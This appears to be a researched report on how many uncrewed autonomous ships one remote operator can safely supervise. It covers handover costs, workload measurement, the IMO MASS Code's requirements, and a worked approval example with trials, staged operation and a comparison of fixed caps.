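Transferring ships to another operator can take more time than supervising them. Suppose an operator is about to spend 90 minutes guiding a ship into port and gives three open-sea ships to a colleague. Each transfer takes five minutes of both operators' time, because one has to explain the ship's situation and the other has to check it. Handing over all three ships and later returning them takes 60 minutes of the operators' combined time, while supervising them during the approach would take only 45.

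Moving D instead takes ten minutes. A colleague who specialises in port approaches could take over D until it berths, while the first operator keeps the three ships they already know. Van den Broek suggests the opposite, moving the other ships. That works better for an unexpected problem, because the operator already understands the ship in trouble. A planned handover of D has to happen early, while the ship still has plenty of room to manoeuvre, or the specialist will start the hardest part of the voyage without a good understanding of the situation.

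Software that moves ships between operators whenever an operator's load crosses a single limit could make these problems much worse. With a limit of 70 per cent, an operator whose load moved between 68 and 72 per cent would repeatedly give away the same ship and take it back. Separate limits, such as 80 per cent for giving a ship away and 55 per cent for taking it back, would prevent this.

Every transfer also creates a moment when two people may each think the other is watching the ship. Jung and colleagues recommend defining each role's tasks and duties clearly, so that workload and accountability are clear. This is easier when each operator keeps the same ships for the whole watch. In a shared fleet, the first operator should remain responsible until the second has confirmed the ship's position, traffic, active commands and known faults. Software can propose a transfer, but it shouldn't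 complete it until an operator has accepted.

A ship may also have several operators in a day but only one master, the person in overall charge. Christensen and colleagues note that under the international draft code, changes to the voyage plan need the master's approval. If control of a ship passes from a centre in Europe to one in America for the night, as Van den Broek suggests, the new operator has to know who the master is and how to reach them quickly.

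### Schedules or measured workload?

A centre can change how many ships an operator supervises when the schedule shows that demand will rise, or when sensors show that the operator is already working hard.

Measuring workload can detect increases from causes that no schedule includes. Kongsberg describes trials in which vessel traffic operators from Canada and Norway worked through simulated scenarios with workloads ranging from normal to excessive. The operators' recorded physical responses increased with the load. This supports using such signals to compare workloads, but a centre would still need to know the level at which to reassign one of an operator's ships.

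The measurements also lag behind events. Suppose software averages an operator's utilisation over the last ten minutes and calls in a colleague when the average reaches 85 per cent. If an emergency raises utilisation from 50 to 100 per cent, the average takes seven minutes to reach that limit, and the colleague then has to learn the situation. The longest overload at Fort Campbell lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. If utilisation rose from 50 to 100 per cent for that long, the average would reach only 68 per cent and the software would not call anyone. Averaging over a shorter period would make the software respond sooner, but also to brief bursts of activity.

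Schedules give hours of warning, enough to bring in a colleague and transfer a ship calmly. Rizvanolli and John's software plans a single ship's work in half-hour steps. It took less than ten seconds on an ordinary laptop, so a centre could redo such a plan whenever an arrival time changes. They recommend extending this kind of scheduling to several ships with different levels of automation. But a schedule can't include unexpected events, such as a sensor failure or a fishing fleet in a new place.

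The number of vessels within a few miles, the visibility and the delay on the data link all change before the operator's heart rate does. A centre could set the number of ships per operator for each hour from the schedule, then lower it if live data from the ships show worse conditions. Measured workload would be a last check. It should be used only to reduce the number of ships, because a calm operator may have missed a problem.

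## How is a safe number of ships per operator set and approved?

The international code for autonomous ships sets no limit on how many ships one operator may supervise. A company has to justify its ratio to each ship's flag state, the country where the ship is registered, but the code leaves much of the method unspecified. A sound justification is based on the worst plausible overlap of problems, because an operator whose average workload is light can still reach a third ship too late when two others already need attention.

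### What the international code requires

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July 2026. It is voluntary (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026), so each government decides whether to apply it. The code covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main safety convention, generally those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. Passenger ferries and ships that trade within one country therefore depend mainly on national rules.

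IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* gives 2030 as the target for adopting a mandatory version of its code for autonomous ships and 2032 for its entry into force. Several delegations called that timeline unrealistic and suggested 2036. In the meantime, IMO plans an "experience-building phase" to collect evidence from ships in service, and left its design to the committee's December 2026 session.

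IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session* records an agreement that one master may be responsible for several autonomous ships at the same time "under certain conditions", which IMO's committees were to work out. The adopted code contains neither that permission nor any conditions. It requires every ship to have exactly one master at any moment but doesn't limit how many ships a master may be responsible for.

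Other provisions limit when ships can share a master. A master may work from a remote operation centre but must be on board if anyone else is, so only ships with nobody aboard could share a master on land. That master must receive every ship's alerts at all times and be able to take control of a ship during an emergency alarm until the emergency is over. A master of three ships would still be in charge of the other two during that time. Handing over command of those two would be slow, because the code requires that the new master first have enough time to understand each ship's situation.

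The code sets clearer conditions for operators. A remote operations centre with several ships needs a separate minimum safe manning document for each one, which sets out the posts the ship needs and whether people fill them on board or on land. The centre also needs a "MASS ROC Master Plan" for watchkeeping and other tasks across the fleet, and every flag state that issued one of the manning documents has to approve it. This is the closest the code comes to requiring formal approval of a vessel-per-operator ratio, because a company would have to explain in the plan how one person can stand watch for several ships.

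The code gives the example of a centre whose operators are approved to control one ship. When a second ship is added, it may be necessary to review the assumptions behind that approval. The word "may" leaves the flag state to decide whether a review is needed.

Under the code, operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over from the automation, with "ample time" to understand the situation. This is difficult to reconcile with any ratio above one, because an operator who is steering ship A around traffic is not prepared to take over ship B. A company could argue that B can keep itself safe until the operator is free, but the code doesn't define how much time is ample. The general standard in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, doesn't settle this either, because a conventional ship has an officer on watch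 who is responsible only for that ship.

The code also adds to the older rules on bridge alarms. A workstation that shows alerts from several ships must group them by ship, and the operator must be able to pass one ship's alerts to another workstation. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm. But the code gives no method for deciding which ship needs help first.

A centre's certificates give little information about how many ships each operator supervises. The International Association of Classification Societies' *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026) pointed out that the draft certificate for a centre assumed a single ship, although one workstation might connect to several. In the final version, a centre still needs one certificate per ship, and the form has space for only one ship's details. A centre with three ships would therefore hold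 the same three certificates whether it used one operator or three. However, the record attached to each certificate has a section for the centre's limitations, with examples that include the "human element" and the number of control stations. A flag state could write a maximum number of ships per operator there.

### National rules and classification societies

The United Kingdom has a similar rule on masters for small uncrewed vessels. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators* allows only one person at a time to be the master of a remotely operated vessel. The vessel must also meet the minimum manning levels in the Workboat Code throughout the voyage. The number of vessels per operator depends on whether one person can count towards the manning of two vessels at once, which the one-master rule doesn't cover.

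Classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and inspect them, often do the detailed checking for flag states. In 2024 one of them, DNV, introduced a class notation (a label for a ship's special features) for autonomous and remotely operated ships. According to Neurohr and colleagues, it has separate versions for navigation, engineering, operations and safety, and each shows how people or software control that function and from where. DNV also publishes a process for approving novel designs and a standard for operators' skills. Neurohr and colleagues give no ratio for any of these in their summary, and because the notation describes one ship, it can't show how many others the operator supervises.

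Neurohr and colleagues point out that existing methods treat remote control as one of the ship's functions, so assessors examine the control centre as part of each ship's hazard analysis. Three ships that share an operator could each pass their analysis on the assumption that the operator is free to help, even though the operator can't help all three at once.

### A hazard database for remote centres

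To make certification more efficient, Neurohr and colleagues propose a database of hazards that any centre could use. Each entry would describe a hazard, its causes, the possible harm and ways to reduce the risk. After analysing a particular ship and centre, assessors would add their findings, in general terms, to the database for the next applicant.

The entries would fall into four categories: the data link, the workstation, the operator, and functions that work as designed but are still inadequate. The last category includes a display that overloads the operator with information and one that gives too little warning that its data are out of date.

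Neurohr and colleagues compare 15 methods of analysis, four of which cover all these categories or could be extended to them. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then maps who controls what, looks for commands that would be unsafe to give or to leave out, and works out how each could come about. For an operator with two ships, the analyst might list "no command reaches ship B in time". Possible causes would include an operator who is busy with ship A, an alarm hidden among others, and a command sent to the wrong ship.

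Neurohr and colleagues' model would miss most of these because it contains only one workstation and one ship. They also have not yet carried out a hazard analysis to fill the database. Before a company could use the database to support a ratio, someone would have to add hazards that arise only with several ships, such as fog that makes them all request help at once. The database would also be better for reminding assessors of a hazard than for showing how often it occurs, because the frequency depends on the route and the fleet.

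### Setting the pass criteria for three coastal ships

The figures in the following example are invented. A company wants one operator to supervise three uncrewed cargo ships, A, B and C, which use the same strait. A relief operator, who also covers other desks, can sometimes help.

The company and the flag state first agree on which overlapping requests for help are credible, meaning expected at least once in ten years. In the worst credible case, fog in the strait makes all three ships request help at once while the relief operator is busy. Each ship can keep itself safe for six minutes after requesting help, a period the company calls the holding time. The company and the flag state then agree on the pass criteria before testing starts, so that the company can't choose easier ones after seeing the results.

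| Step | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Task analysis | An operator guiding a ship into port has no other ships |
| Capacity model | Routine checks and ordinary requests take less than 70 per cent of the operator's time |
| Simulated requests | In the worst credible overlap, every ship gets a useful command within its holding time |
| Human trials | 59 operators each face that overlap once, with no late command and none to the wrong ship |
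| Staged operation | No late or wrong-ship command in 90 days of service or in monthly drills |

### Task analysis and the capacity model

A task analysis lists everything the operator has to do, what information each task needs, and which tasks the operator can safely interrupt. EMSA's *Competences for MASS ROC Operators*, part of the same European study as the report by Jung and colleagues, gives a detailed example that models the work for three types of ship, from voyage planning and cargo handling to maintenance and emergencies. EMSA also proposes separate roles for navigators, engineers and system administrators, each monitoring a fleet. A company that uses these roles would need an analysis for each, because three ships may be easy for the engineer but too many for the navigator.

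Under the international code, the company has to submit a summary of which tasks people do and which the automation does, in normal conditions and in emergencies. The summary should be detailed enough for the flag state to evaluate the operators' expected workload.

In the example, the analysis shows that an operator can't interrupt a port approach, so the company has a different operator take over each ship before it enters port. Task analysis is good at finding conflicts like this, but it can't show how long real operators take or whether they notice an alarm.

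The capacity model comes next. Suppose each ship needs a four-minute check and can then go 16 minutes alone. The fan-out, or the most ships one operator could handle, is 16/4 + 1 = 5, so three ships appear to be well within capacity. Their checks take 12 minutes in every 20, or 60 per cent of the operator's time. If each ship also needs ten minutes of help every 12 hours on average, the total rises to 64 per cent and the proposal passes.

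The proposal passes only narrowly. If each check took five minutes, checks would fill 15 minutes in every 21, and the total would rise to 76 per cent of the operator's time. In the previous section's demand budget, each coastal ship takes a third of an operator's time, so three would take 100 per cent. The company therefore has to measure the check time with its own operators and displays. A capacity model is an easy way to rule out a proposal, but it isn't enough to approve one, because the 64 per cent is only an average.

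### Simulating the requests

If the ships' requests were independent, all three would call within the same ten minutes about once every 2.4 years. Suppose fog affects the strait on 20 days a year and makes all three call together each time. A simulation that left out fog would then miss nearly all the times when the three ships call at once.

When the fog comes, the operator turns first to ship A, which is closest to other traffic, and can't leave it for two minutes. B and C each need a first command that makes them safe for longer, such as an order to slow down. Suppose giving each command usually takes the operator a minute and a half, including the time to understand the ship's situation, but takes three minutes one time in ten.

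On average, C gets its command after 5.3 minutes, within its holding time of six. But the command takes 6.5 minutes if the operator is slow with either B or C, and eight if they are slow with both. The arrangement would therefore pass a criterion based on the average, even though it fails in the 19 per cent of surges where the operator is slow with at least one of the two.

The company responds by making the ships slow down earlier in poor visibility, which extends their holding time to nine minutes. Even the slowest case then leaves a minute to spare, and the proposal passes. The company could also have used the simulation to compare other remedies, such as a second relief operator. The simulation can't show whether operators ever take longer than three minutes, or whether they would notice all three requests. It also covers only the shared causes that someone thought to include.

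### Trials with operators

Human trials test those assumptions. Each operator should face the overlap at an unpredictable moment late in a full-length watch, on the displays the centre will use in service. Some runs should also include false alarms and a problem that raises no alarm, but the company should count these separately because they don't test how the operator handles the overlap.

The number 59 comes from a simple calculation. If operators truly failed 5 per cent of the time, the chance of 59 runs in a row without a failure would be:

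0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A perfect result would therefore be good evidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. Testing 12 operators five times each would give weaker evidence, because people learn from the first run and one person's runs tend to be similar. If 12 operators did one run each, a perfect result would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22 per cent.

Even a failure rate of 5 per cent may be too high, because with 20 surges a year it would mean one late command a year. To show with the same confidence that late commands happen no more than once in ten years, the company would need about 600 perfect runs, which is hardly practical. It can instead reduce the number of surges that one operator handles alone, by putting a second operator on duty whenever the forecast includes fog. If forecasts miss two foggy days a year, and the second operator prevents late commands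 on the other 18, the 5 per cent rate means one late command in ten years.

Simulator trials are the best way to see how people handle an overlap without endangering a ship. But participants expect something to go wrong, so the results probably overstate how well they would perform in real operations. Under the code, simulation can be part of the testing but should not replace full-scale tests, and operators should take part in realistic tests before the centre gets its certificate.

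### Staged operation and stepping back

The last step is to add ships in service one at a time, as Massterly has done. The code provides for a provisional certificate for testing at sea, limited to a period and area that the flag state sets, and calls for extra protection during the tests. In the example, the company could start with a second operator at the next desk, ready to take over any of the three ships.

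A trial with no surges in workload provides little evidence of how an operator would handle one. If unforecast fog arrives twice a year on average, there is a 61 per cent chance that none will arrive in 90 days. The company therefore adds monthly drills in which all three ships request help at the same time, in clear weather and open water. The drills also test whether the data link and displays can handle three ships at once, which a simulator may not show. However, operators may respond differently when they know the water is clear than they would in real fog.

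Staged operation also needs a rule, agreed in advance, for reducing the number of ships per operator. The company returns to two ships per operator the same day if a command comes after a ship's holding time has run out or goes to the wrong ship. It does the same if a ship waits more than seven minutes twice in 90 days, which suggests the margin is shrinking even if nothing has gone wrong yet. It can go back to three ships only after finding the cause and repeating the human trials.

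This rule works only if the company has enough operators to carry it out. Six ships need two operators if each supervises three ships, but three operators if each supervises two. If no third operator is available, two of the six ships have to stay in port. A manager may be tempted to explain away a late command to avoid this, so the flag state should receive the waiting times directly from the centre's records.

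The approval also shouldn't last indefinitely. The code requires the company to re-evaluate its description of the operation after changes to hardware, software or management. A new display or a software update can change how long a check takes, and in this example one extra minute per check would fail the capacity model.

### Fixed caps or case-by-case approval

A much simpler approach would be a fixed cap, such as three ships per operator. An inspector could enforce it by counting the ships at each desk, and companies couldn't undercut one another by assigning each operator more ships than that. A cap would also help authorities that can't judge a complicated safety case. IMO records the view that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships effectively.

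A cap would also prevent companies from choosing a flag state for its lenient rules. Every flag state involved has to approve a centre's plan, so a company with ships under several flags needs approval from the strictest. But it could avoid that by registering its whole fleet with the least demanding state.

One argument against a cap is that a number low enough for a crowded strait would waste operators' capacity in mid-ocean. A cap would also count all ships equally, although a ship that can hold its position safely for an hour needs much less from its operator than one that needs an answer within a minute. Companies would have less reason to build the first kind if doing so didn't let each operator supervise more ships. Companies may also treat a legal maximum as proof of safety, so a cap of three could encourage operators to keep three ships in conditions where one is all they can safely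 supervise.

Case-by-case approval can take all of this into account, but the company produces most of the evidence and has a financial interest in the result. An authority would also have to check many assumptions in the example's five steps, including the holding time, the frequency of fog and the slowest response.

It is probably better to set a default of one ship per operator and let a company exceed it only with evidence for a particular kind of ship, route and voyage phase. The flag state would write the resulting limits into the record attached to the centre's certificate, for example three ships in the strait, two if fog is forecast and one during a port approach. An inspector could then check the number of ships against those limits almost as easily as against a universal cap. The code requires centres to store operating data for at least 30 days and hand them over on request, so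 an inspector could also check the night watches. But a yearly inspection might find only the last month's data, so the flag state should require centres to keep records of ship assignments for longer.
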